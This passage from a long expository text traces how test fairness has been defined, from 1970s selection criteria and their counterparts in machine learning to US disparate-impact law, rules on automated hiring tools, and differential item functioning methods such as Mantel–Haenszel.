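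Criterion 3 has the opposite effect. When validity falls to 0.25, it allows a correlation of only 0.05 between group and score, because a test that barely reflects performance should barely reflect a group difference in performance.

As a test improves, the first three criteria converge. At a validity of 0.9 they allow correlations of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18, and with perfect prediction they all allow 0.20. Criterion 4 agrees with them only if the groups do not differ in performance. Thorndike's criterion is always the geometric mean of criteria 1 and 3 (0.2 is the square root of 0.4 × 0.1). Darlington did not think this was a reason to prefer it. He remarked that a compromise might satisfy nobody, since people in his field did not usually choose definitions that way.

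A causal argument for criterion 3 is that if ability determines test scores, group membership should make no further difference to the scores of equally able people. This closely resembles the definition of measurement bias. But John Hunter and Frank Schmidt objected, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, that researchers usually have only a stand-in for ability, such as a grade average earned four years after the test. Those grades cannot have caused the earlier scores, and people with equal grades may have differed in ability when they took the test, so a score difference between them is not necessarily an error.

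Darlington rejected all four criteria as definitions of a fair test. He wanted institutions to decide openly how much they valued selecting members of a particular group and to express that value as a number, k. If a minority applicant who will perform at level Y is as desirable as a majority applicant who will perform at Y + k, the institution subtracts k from the majority applicants' predicted performance and then selects the applicants with the highest results. With k at half a standard deviation of performance, the institution in Cole's case would admit 20 per cent of each group. Cole worried that people who focused on the value of selecting someone might overlook the harm to those who were selected and then failed. But Darlington's method makes the preference explicit, whereas the other definitions can produce lower cutoffs for one group without anyone having to say how much they value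 that group's representation.

### Petersen and Novick: what about the people rejected?

The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its March 1976 issue to fair selection. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick compared the existing definitions and found that the rules of Thorndike, Cole and Linn were inconsistent with one another and internally.

Each of the three rules concerns selection and success. Petersen and Novick asked what would happen if an institution applied the same principle to rejection and failure. Suppose the college in the example has fewer places and takes only 250 people from A, half as many as would succeed. Under Thorndike's rule it must then take 150 from B, again half as many as would succeed. But it then rejects 750 people from A, where 500 would fail, and 850 from B, where 700 would fail. That is 1.5 rejections per expected failure in A and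 only 1.2 in B. To raise B's figure to 1.5, the college would have to reject 1,050 people from B, which is impossible because B has only 1,000 applicants.

Cole's rule has the same problem. When the college takes 340 people from B, it selects 80 per cent of the potential successes in each group, but it rejects 86 per cent of the potential failures in B and 80 per cent of those in A. Under Linn's rule, the college takes 200 people from B, and 80 per cent of those selected from each group succeed, but 82.5 per cent of those rejected from B would have failed, compared with 80 per cent of those rejected from A.

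Petersen and Novick therefore also considered paired conditions. One pair combines Cole's rule with its counterpart for failures:

P(X ≥ x_g | Y ≥ y\*) and P(X < x_g | Y < y\*) are both equal across groups.

The other pair does the same for Linn's rule:

P(Y ≥ y\* | X ≥ x_g) and P(Y < y\* | X < x_g) are both equal across groups.

They recommended neither pair because, they argued, both require unusual circumstances. For the pair based on Cole's rule, they argued that the same share of each group would have to succeed. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this is a mistake, as the example confirms. The college could select 240 of the 300 people in B who would succeed and reject 560 of the 700 who would fail, which is 80 per cent of each, as in A. But it would have to select 380 people. The 340 highest scorers already include 240 successes, so the other 40 would all have to be people who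 would fail. Nobody would run admissions this way, so the pair can be arithmetically possible and still unacceptable in practice.

Cleary's approach avoids this kind of contradiction. Dorans and Cook explain in *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement* that it uses every level of the score, while the three ratios reduce scores to "selected" or "rejected". An institution that ranks people by predicted performance makes the same decisions whether it aims to choose the best or turn away the worst.

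Petersen and Novick concluded that the ideas of culture-fairness and group parity were "neither useful nor tenable". That goes further than their mathematics, which proved that an institution can't meet all the goals at once, not that each goal is worthless. Cole also had a reason to care more about applicants who would succeed than about those who would fail. A rejected applicant who would have done well has lost a career, while one who would have failed may have been spared a wasted year. Someone who accepts that argument need not treat the two kinds of applicant symmetrically.

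It was harder to answer the practical objection that, as Dorans and Cook note, an institution never finds out how many of its rejected applicants would have succeeded. Both Thorndike's ratio and Cole's require that number, so the institution can compute only Linn's from its own records. Cole assumed that past experience would provide the averages, spreads and correlations for all applicants and that the distributions were normal, which are strong assumptions about people the institution has always rejected.

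### Ethics and expected utility

Hunter and Schmidt argued in 1976 that the dispute was fundamentally ethical. They distinguished three positions. Under *unqualified individualism*, an institution should choose the applicants with the highest predicted performance, using any information that improves the prediction, including race or sex. *Qualified individualists* also want to choose by merit but refuse to use group membership, even if it would improve the prediction. Supporters of *quotas* hold that each group should receive a certain share of the places, such as its share of the population.

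These positions lead to different decisions at the invented college where a common line overpredicted group B's grades. An unqualified individualist would use separate lines and require 567 points from applicants in B but 500 from those in A. A qualified individualist would consider this discrimination and apply the same cutoff to everyone, even knowing that the predictions for B are too high. A supporter of quotas would first decide how many places B should get, then set the cutoff to fill them. On this view, Thorndike's and Cole's rules are formulas for calculating the size of a quota. All three could use more data to predict the results of each policy, but not to decide which policy is fair.

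Several other participants had reached similar conclusions. Thorndike wrote in 1974 that a person's values are deeply involved in judging what counts as fair use of a test. Linn wrote in 1976 that values were implicit in the models and that researchers needed to address them explicitly. He also warned that the criterion itself might be measured unfairly. None of the new ratios solves this problem, because they are all calculated as if the criterion measured success accurately.

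Petersen and Novick proposed instead stating the values as numbers and choosing the policy with the highest expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection*, developed a version that she traced to a 1975 paper by Alan Gross and Wen-huey Su and to her own work of 1974. In this *threshold* model, the value of an outcome depends only on whether a person's performance reaches the level that counts as success.

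There are four possible outcomes, since the institution can accept or reject a person who would succeed or fail. Let the gain be the value of accepting a person who would succeed instead of rejecting them, and the loss be the cost of accepting a person who would fail instead of rejecting them. If p is an applicant's chance of success, the institution should accept whenever p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × loss, or

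p > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

If the gain from a success equals the loss from a failure, the institution accepts anyone with more than a 50 per cent chance of success. If it values a success from a disadvantaged group one and a half times as much, it accepts members of that group with more than a 40 per cent chance, because 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4. The difference between the two cutoffs comes from a stated value judgement, which others can see and dispute. Petersen worked out the solution for institutions with and without a limit on how many people they can select.

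The method is coherent and avoids the contradictions between selection and rejection because it considers all four outcomes at once. But somebody still has to decide that a success from one group is worth 1.5 rather than 1.2 or 2, and the mathematics doesn't help with that. A single value for each outcome is also crude, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out about similar calculations in machine learning. For example, refusing a loan for education is likely to affect a person's life very differently from refusing one for a holiday home, but a standard evaluation counts both refusals as the same error.

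### Why the debate faded

According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on mathematical definitions of fair testing seems to have stopped almost immediately after the 1976 issue. They suggest it was too unclear when to prefer one competing definition over another. Petersen and Novick had proved that better statistics would not reconcile the rival ratios, and the utility approach left the remaining question to policy makers. In 2001, Cole herself called the results of this period disappointing because nobody had found an agreed way to determine whether a test was fair. She added that the profession's views of fairness often clashed with the public's.

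Cleary's regression method was easy to calculate and remained the most widely used selection model, according to Dorans and Cook. Some testers turned from selection to individual test questions, which testing companies could check and replace without first deciding what colleges owed their applicants. Some employment agencies later adjusted scores by group without an agreed theory of fair selection.

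### The same definitions in machine learning

Computer scientists revived the problem from about 2011, when banks, employers and courts were starting to rely on models that predict people's behavior. They use different terms but often the same mathematics. In lending, for example, the application replaces the test, the model's output replaces the score, and repayment replaces college grades. Hutchinson and Mitchell matched the old definitions to the new ones.

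| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Author's position | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorndike, 1971 | Number selected ÷ number who would succeed | Proposed it | None in common use |
| Darlington's criterion 4, 1971 | Average score | Explored it | Demographic parity (approximately) |
| Cole, 1973 | Share of potential successes selected | Advocated it | Equal opportunity |
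| Linn, 1973 | Success rate among those selected | Explored it | Predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Share of potential successes selected, and share of potential failures rejected | Explored it | Equalized odds |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Success rate among those selected, and failure rate among those rejected | Explored it | Sufficiency |

*Demographic parity* usually means that a model selects the same share of each group. In the example, the college would have to take 500 people from B, and at least 200 of them would fail because only 300 could succeed. Darlington's version is weaker because two groups with the same average score can have different spreads, and then more people from one group score above a high cutoff. *Sufficiency* means that group membership adds no information about the outcome once the score or decision is known. If Cleary's condition holds for every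 group, and scores and grades follow a joint normal distribution, the scores also satisfy sufficiency.

The conflict between the definitions returned too. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that some American courts used to judge how likely defendants were to reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the score had labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that people with the same label reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. ProPublica was applying one half of equalized odds, and the company was essentially applying predictive parity. Both descriptions could be accurate because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups and the predictions were far from perfect. In the same way, a college that takes 200 people from B can satisfy Linn's test while failing Cole's. Hutchinson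 and Mitchell found the same conflict in a 1976 article by Richard Sawyer and colleagues, who contrasted equal treatment for equal predictions with equal selection for equal success.

None of these definitions can show why the groups differ. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced an equivalent of Cole's criterion to machine learning and described two situations with different causes that no check based only on scores, outcomes and group membership could tell apart. The psychologist Anne Anastasi had made much the same point about tests in 1961, writing that no score can "reveal the origin of the behavior it reflects".

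## 1971–1991 and since: Selection rates, adjusted scores and US law

American courts had to rule on employment tests before psychometricians agreed on what made selection fair. In March 1971, the year Thorndike and Darlington published their articles, the Supreme Court explained how Title VII of the Civil Rights Act applied to such tests. A court first compares the share of each group that passes, rather than the errors of prediction that Cleary started from. If the shares differ enough, the employer has to show that the test is related to the job.

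### Griggs v. Duke Power

Until 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina only as labourers, in jobs that paid less than any in the all-white operating departments. It introduced written tests for the better jobs on the day Title VII took effect. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel notes this timing in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion otherwise hostile to the legal doctrine that came out of the resulting lawsuit. The company also required a high-school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men.

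In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, the Supreme Court considered whether an employer may keep such requirements if they exclude far more Black applicants and have no significant relation to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the justices ruled unanimously for the Black employees because Duke Power had no evidence that either requirement picked out better workers. White employees without diplomas, whom the company had hired under the old rules, were still doing their jobs well.

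Lawyers call this kind of discrimination *disparate impact*. An employer applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule excludes one group more often and the employer cannot justify it. The Court wrote that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Duke Power's tests could have measured general intelligence with equal accuracy in both groups and still failed this standard, because it depends on what the job requires.

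### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which gave employers a rule of thumb for how large a difference in selection rates could get them into trouble. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, published the guidelines in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the rule, which is still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies will generally suspect adverse impact if a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

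Suppose a factory tests 200 white and 100 Black applicants and hires 120 and 42 of them, respectively. The selection rates are 60 and 42 per cent, so the *adverse impact ratio* is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold. The factory would have had to hire 48 Black applicants to reach it. When there are few applicants, a single hire can change the ratio a lot. If an employer hires five of ten white applicants and four of ten Black applicants, the ratio is exactly 0.80, but one fewer Black hire lowers it to 0.60. The Guidelines therefore allow agencies to disregard a low ratio based on very few people. They also allow agencies to act on a ratio above the threshold if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

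The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. On the engineering school's mathematics test, group A averaged 620 and group B 580, with a standard deviation of 80 in each. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, three cutoffs give these results:

| Cutoff | Selected from A | Selected from B | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 517 | 90% | 78% | 0.87 |
| 620 | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
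| 723 | 10% | 4% | 0.37 |

The same test passes the four-fifths rule with a lenient cutoff and fails it with a strict one. Like a gap in average scores, the ratio of selection rates can help agencies decide which tests to investigate, but it cannot show whether a test is biased.

### Showing that a test is job-related

An employer can keep using a test that has adverse impact if it *validates* the test, that is, gathers evidence that the test suits the job. The Guidelines describe three ways to do this. A criterion-related study correlates scores with job performance. A content study shows that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study must show both that the test measures some characteristic and that the characteristic matters for the job.

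The Guidelines use psychometricians' idea of bias only as part of this defence. A test may be unfair to a group that typically scores lower if the difference does not show up in job performance. Employers who do a criterion-related study are supposed to check for this when they have enough data. A gap in scores that matches a gap in performance does not make the test unfair in this sense, which is close to Cleary's view.

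Who has to prove what has changed over time. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that an employer need only produce some evidence of a business reason, and that the people suing had to prove it inadequate. Congress reversed this part of the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII. Since then, a case that gets as far as trial has had three steps:

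1. The people suing prove that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the people suing can still win by proving that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity". A correlation of 0.2 with supervisors' ratings might satisfy one court and not another.

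### The General Aptitude Test Battery

Government employment offices faced the same problem on a much larger scale. The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) was a set of 12 short tests that the U.S. Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, supplied to state offices for matching job seekers to vacancies. In the early 1980s, based on research by John Hunter, the Service began to promote it as a predictor of performance in almost every job. Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average. If an office had set a cutoff that 20 per cent of white applicants met, about 3 per cent of Black applicants would have qualified for referral, roughly 0.16 times the white rate.

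From 1981, the Service therefore had state offices convert scores to percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. The National Academies, whose National Research Council later reviewed the programme, give an example from one family of jobs in which a Black applicant with 283 points and a white applicant with 327 both received a score of 70 and the same priority for referral. Employers saw the score but not the applicant's group.

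Applicants did not necessarily know either. *Civil Rights* (1991), in the libertarian magazine Reason, described a man named Holman who took the test in Virginia in December 1989. According to his handout, a score of 50 would mean "you scored higher than 49 percent of the people nationwide". That was false, because the office would compare him only with people in his own group. This was a serious fault in how the government carried out the policy, whatever the policy's merits.

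In 1986 the Justice Department objected that the practice was illegal discrimination, and the Department of Labor asked for a scientific review. A National Research Council committee published the review, *Fairness in Employment Testing*, in 1989.

### What the committee found

The committee first lowered the estimate of the test's validity. The Employment Service had been relying on correlations with job performance of about 0.5, after statistical corrections. The committee put the typical figure at about 0.3, with most jobs between 0.2 and 0.4. Newer studies had found lower correlations than older ones, and the committee thought some of Hunter's corrections were too generous, particularly his assumption that supervisors' ratings were quite unreliable, which made the corrected correlations larger. At 0.3, test scores account for 9 per cent of the variance in performance.

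It also compared the groups in 72 studies that each had at least 50 Black and 50 non-minority workers. The average uncorrected correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.12 for Black workers and 0.19 for non-minority workers, so the test was a weak predictor for both groups and weaker for Black workers. But a common regression line did not underpredict Black workers' performance. If anything, it predicted slightly too high, as Cleary and Temp had found with the SAT. By Cleary's definition, there was no bias against Black applicants for an adjustment to correct.

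The committee supported the adjustment for a different reason, the one behind Cole's equal opportunity model: an imperfect test turns away a larger share of the capable people in the lower-scoring group. Suppose the validity is 0.3 in both groups, one regression line fits everyone, and the minority averages one standard deviation lower on the test. It then averages only 0.3 standard deviations lower in performance. Call workers capable if they would perform above the majority's average. With normal distributions, the results are:

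| Rule | Capable majority applicants selected | Capable minority applicants selected | Capable among selected majority | Capable among selected minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff, at the majority's average score | 60% | 23% | 60% | 56% |
| Top half of each group | 60% | 62% | 60% | 47% |

Under the single cutoff, 77 per cent of capable minority applicants are rejected, compared with 40 per cent of capable majority applicants. Ranking people within their own group almost removes this difference but does worse on Linn's criterion, because a smaller share of the minority applicants selected turn out to be capable.

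Within-group percentiles remove the whole score gap, which is a little more than the argument justifies. If d is the gap in test scores and r is the validity, the remaining gap between equally capable workers from the two groups is d × (1 − r²). With d = 1 and r = 0.3, this is 0.91, so the argument justifies nearly the full adjustment. With r = 0.9 it would be only 0.19, and with a perfect test it would be zero, so no adjustment would be justified.

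The committee recommended that employment offices continue to adjust the scores of Black and Hispanic applicants when deciding whom to refer. To deal with the secrecy, it wanted the offices to report both the applicant's percentile within their group, with the group named, and an unadjusted estimate of the applicant's chance of performing better than average.

### For and against the adjustment

The committee's arithmetic is right, but critics pointed out that a weak test harms capable people with low scores in every group. A white applicant with 283 points may also be a better worker than the test suggests, and if one regression line fits both groups, his chance of success is no higher than that of a Black applicant with the same score. Within-group scoring nevertheless gave him a lower percentile and a lower place in the queue. The case for balancing errors between racial groups rather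 than, for example, between rich and poor families depends on history and policy, not on a validity coefficient. The National Academies acknowledged that within-group scoring was "without question race-conscious".

Supporters could reply that Title VII requires employers to consider race, and that a public employment service had better reason than most to avoid shutting Black job seekers out of good jobs. Because the test was a weak predictor, the adjustment also reduced predicted performance only slightly. In the example, replacing a majority applicant at the group's average with a minority applicant at that group's average lowers predicted performance by 0.3 standard deviations. That loss is real, but far smaller than the full standard deviation between their scores might suggest. Offices could also rank people by score within each group, which kept more of the test's benefit than abandoning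 it would have.

The two sides mostly disagreed about whom to treat as equals. Supporters compared workers who would perform equally well, while critics compared applicants with the same score. Darlington had shown in 1971 that no imperfect test satisfies both standards when the groups differ in performance.

### The ban of 1991

Within two years Congress passed a ban, with support from both parties and very little opposition. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it illegal to adjust employment test scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and within-group scoring of the GATB ended.

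The ban affects almost every definition of fair selection from the 1970s. Thorndike's and Cole's criteria usually require a lower cutoff for the group with lower scores, which an employer may no longer set. Linn's can require a higher cutoff for that group, which is also illegal. An employer also cannot add Darlington's bonus k to an applicant's score because of race. Employers may still calculate all these quantities to check how a test performs, but they cannot use group-specific scores or cutoffs to make them equal across groups.

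The ban also rules out the usual remedy for bias in Cleary's sense. If a common regression line underpredicts women's performance, an employer cannot convert women's scores with a separate equation, even though this would make the predictions more accurate. Of the three ethical positions that Hunter and Schmidt described, the law comes closest to qualified individualism, or selection on merit without regard to group.

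An employer with a valid test and a large gap in scores between groups can still look for other predictors, give a test of job knowledge more weight than one of abstract reasoning, or rewrite the test, as long as everyone faces the same rules. In the 1984 Golden Rule settlement, for example, a testing company agreed to favour questions with smaller racial gaps. A newer version of the problem is whether an employer may train a scoring model to produce smaller gaps.

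Employers have less room to make changes once people have taken a test. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that throwing out the results was racial discrimination. To justify it, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose such a suit, and a gap in pass rates was not enough.

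### The federal government turns against disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). That December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own regulations under Title VI, which covers universities with federal funding.

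On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unconstitutional. It argued mainly that almost every selection method has some adverse impact, and that employers who fear a lawsuit will hire by race to avoid one. The office would let an employer defend a practice by showing only that it reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and would presume that aptitude tests and even SAT scores are job-related. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well, taking cost into account.

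The table of cutoffs above supports part of this argument. With a gap of half a standard deviation, any reasonably strict cutoff fails the four-fifths rule. But employers who fail the rule may keep a test that they can validate. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that validation is too burdensome, and counts 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. Those counts show that the paperwork is heavy, but they don't measure how many employers hire by race to avoid it.

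The presumption in favour of aptitude tests has some empirical support, since the GATB predicted performance at least weakly in most jobs, but it is a poor substitute for evidence about a particular use. Under such a presumption, Duke Power's employees would have had to show that the company's tests were irrational.

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. It does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Former agency leaders have warned that relying on it is risky for employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

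Agencies have begun to act on it. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the Guidelines from its government hiring rules effective 31 July 2026, but still requires selection methods to be job-related and based on a sound job analysis. The EEOC planned to withdraw its own version in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) explains that the agency can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so the withdrawal would not change the underlying law. Employers would still have to justify a test with adverse impact if someone sued, but would no longer have an agreed official method for doing so.

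Changes to recordkeeping may matter more for measurement. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers break down their workforce by race and sex. Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so they are not enough on their own to calculate a selection rate. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep the records by race, sex and ethnicity needed to analyse a selection procedure. Without these records, an employer could not compute an adverse impact ratio or check for predictive bias.

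### Automated hiring tools

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues for keeping the doctrine because employers now use AI to screen applicants. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. Intent is then hard to prove, but a person can still compare selection rates and ask whether the tool measures anything the job requires.

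Some states and cities have written rules for these tools. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor divides the share of each group scoring above the overall median by the highest group's share. On the engineering school's test, 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B would score above the median, giving B a ratio of 0.67.

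Employers have to publish the ratios, but the city sets no minimum and does not require evidence that the tool predicts performance. An auditor can therefore approve the calculations for a tool that measures nothing useful. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, come closer to the logic of *Griggs*. They apply the state's discrimination law to automated decisions, require employers to keep the relevant data for four years, and make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whatever their intent.

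The best-known lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in California in 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software. In July 2024 a federal judge let disparate-impact claims proceed against Workday itself, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers using its software. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, which would require evidence about its scores and the jobs. The age claim rests on a separate statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left out of its opinion. Even a judge who adopted the government's new reading of Title VII could therefore let that claim proceed.

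## 1968–1993: Finding biased questions with differential item functioning

The 1991 ban keeps American employers from adjusting scores by race or sex, but test makers may still replace unfair questions before anyone answers them. They first have to find those questions, which Cleary's regression method cannot do. Comparing groups on single questions is also more practical, because a testing company has the answers as soon as people have taken the test, while college grades arrive a year later and may be unfair themselves. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote a later account that describes the change from Cleary's method to comparing single questions as a move to simpler, "less confounded" analyses, in which a company compares each question with the test score, which it controls.

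### Group gaps question by question

Cleary and Hilton published *An Investigation of Item Bias* as an ETS report in 1966 and as a journal article in 1968. They studied twelfth-grade students in integrated high schools who had taken two forms of the PSAT. They divided the students by race, and each race into three socioeconomic levels, then ran an analysis of variance on the verbal and mathematical sections of each form.

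An analysis of variance splits the variation in answers into parts. Some questions are harder than others for everyone, and some groups score higher overall. Cleary and Hilton defined bias as an *interaction* between item and group, which is what remains after removing both of those effects. If white students do 10 percentage points better on every question, there is no interaction, but if they do 30 points better on one question and 10 points better on the rest, that question contributes to an interaction. With such large samples, Cleary and Hilton expected statistically significant effects and found them, so the size of the effects mattered more. They did not think any discrimination came mainly from particular sets of items.

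The method is less crude than comparing the percentage of each group who answer correctly, because it subtracts the average gap between the groups. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model*, an early critique of such methods, describes it as a way to approximately remove the groups' difference in ability from the comparison. But the approximation can be badly wrong, because the method doesn't match students on ability.

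Suppose 70 of every 100 students in group A are strong and 30 are weak, while in group B 30 are strong and 70 are weak. On any given question, a student's chance of answering correctly depends only on whether the student is strong or weak, not on their group.

| Question | Strong students correct | Weak students correct | All of A correct | All of B correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
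| 2 | 80% | 30% | 65% | 45% | 20 points |

An analysis of variance would show an interaction because the gap is five times as large on question 2, yet neither question is biased. The gap is larger on question 2 because that question separates strong students from weak ones much better, and A has more strong students. A researcher who called it biased would mistake impact, the real difference in ability, for a fault in the question. The analysis can also miss bias. If awkward wording lowered B's scores by 10 points on every question, the analysis would count the loss as part of B's generally lower performance and show no interaction.

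Angoff and Ford (1971), in *Item-Race Interaction on a Test of Scholastic Aptitude*, showed that this happens with real data, using answers from Black and white students who took the PSAT in Georgia in 1970. The interaction between item and race became smaller when they matched the two races on mathematical scores and compared them on verbal items, and also when they matched on verbal scores and compared mathematical items. Part of what had looked peculiar to certain questions was therefore a difference in overall performance. They also found moderate interactions when they compared Black students from different cities, and from more and less densely populated areas, so a question can evidently be relatively harder for one group of students than another for reasons other than race.

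### Comparing people of equal ability

*A Method of Assessing Bias in Test Items* (Scheuneman, 1979) defines a question as unbiased if people of the same ability have the same probability of answering it correctly, regardless of their ethnic group. That is, P(correct | θ, g) must be the same for every group g at every ability θ. This is measurement invariance for a single question, and both questions in the table satisfy it.

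Scheuneman used the total score on a set of similar questions as a stand-in for θ, divided it into ranges, and compared ethnic groups within each range. She tried this on the *Metropolitan Readiness Tests*, which schools gave to young children. The total score includes answers to any unfair questions, so matching test-takers on it is partly circular.

Psychometricians now call a difference between matched groups on an item *differential item functioning*, or DIF. The *focal group* is the group they are checking the item for, and the *reference group* is the comparison group.

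### The Mantel–Haenszel procedure

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published their method in 1959 for studies of disease, in which researchers need to compare, say, smokers with non-smokers of the same age. Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer adapted it to test questions in 1988, with test scores in the role of age. It works with *odds*, the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. If 60 per cent of a group answer correctly, the odds are 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. The steps are:

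1. Sort everyone into bands by total score.
2. In each band k, count the reference group's correct answers (A_k) and wrong answers (B_k), the focal group's correct answers (C_k) and wrong answers (D_k), and all test-takers (N_k).
3. Pool the bands into a single odds ratio: α = Σ(A_k × D_k ÷ N_k) ÷ Σ(B_k × C_k ÷ N_k).
4. Convert it to ETS's scale: MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln α.

An invented question has three score bands, each with 100 people from each group:

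| Band | Reference group: correct / wrong | Focal group: correct / wrong | A × D ÷ N | B × C ÷ N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 / 60 | 30 / 70 | 14 | 9 |
| Middle | 60 / 40 | 50 / 50 | 15 | 10 |
| High | 80 / 20 | 70 / 30 | 12 | 7 |
| Sum | | | 41 | 26 |

The pooled odds ratio is 41 ÷ 26, or about 1.58, so the odds of a correct answer are 58 per cent higher in the reference group than among focal-group members with similar scores. The natural logarithm of 1.58 is about 0.455, which makes MH D-DIF about −1.07. Zero would mean no difference, and a negative value means the question is harder for the focal group.

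If half of the focal group answer a question correctly, a value of −1.0 means that about 60 per cent of comparable people in the reference group do, and −1.5 means about 65 per cent. Either disadvantage is noticeable on one question but small over a whole test. The invented question lowers focal group members' scores by a tenth of a mark on average, so ten like it would lower them by one mark.

Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, describes how ETS sorts questions into three categories. The sizes ignore the minus sign.

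| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| A | MH D-DIF is below 1.0, or not significantly different from zero |
| B | Everything between A and C |
| C | MH D-DIF is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0 |

Test assemblers choose questions from category A where they can, and from B if A runs out. The standard error of the invented question's value is about 0.41, so −1.07 differs significantly from zero and the question belongs in B. With a quarter as many test-takers and the same percentages, the standard error would double to 0.82 and the question would be in A. A question may therefore be in category A because it treats both groups alike or because too few people answered it to detect a difference.

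A later ETS review, Zwick's (2012) *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for category C often has a low detection rate, even in large samples. This is partly because a question whose true value is exactly 1.5 will get an estimate below 1.5 in about half of all samples, however many people they include.

Lower thresholds would catch more of these questions but would also flag more questions with no DIF. In a test of 60 questions with no DIF, about three will show statistically significant DIF by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, from the testing organisation ACT, used simulations to check whether features such as test length or item difficulty produced extra false alarms. It found that they did not, but warned that when only about 5 per cent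 of a test's items are flagged, many of those flags could be due to chance.

The procedure is easy to transfer to new kinds of test. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a framework for work tests in which candidates may use an AI assistant. It proposes comparing groups such as those that differ in language background or previous access to AI tools. Hutchinson and Mitchell wrote in 2019 that machine learning had no counterpart to the procedure. They suggested comparing a model's inputs across groups for people with the same output, such as the incomes of borrowers with the same predicted chance of repaying a loan.

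### Logistic regression and differences that change direction

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure produces one odds ratio for all the bands, which is a good summary if the disadvantage is similar in every band. Suppose instead that the reference group gets 40, 60 and 80 per cent correct in the three bands, and the focal group 50, 60 and 70 per cent. Low scorers in the focal group do 10 percentage points better than their counterparts, and high scorers do 10 points worse. Both sums in the formula then come to 34, so the odds ratio is 1 and MH D-DIF is zero.

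Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed *logistic regression* in 1990 to find such cases. The equation has the same layout as the one that researchers use to compare regression lines for Cleary's definition, except that it predicts the log of the odds of a correct answer:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = b0 + b1S + b2G + b3SG

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, S is the matching score, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The researcher fits the equation with S alone, then adds G, then the product SG, and checks after each addition whether the fit improves more than chance would explain.

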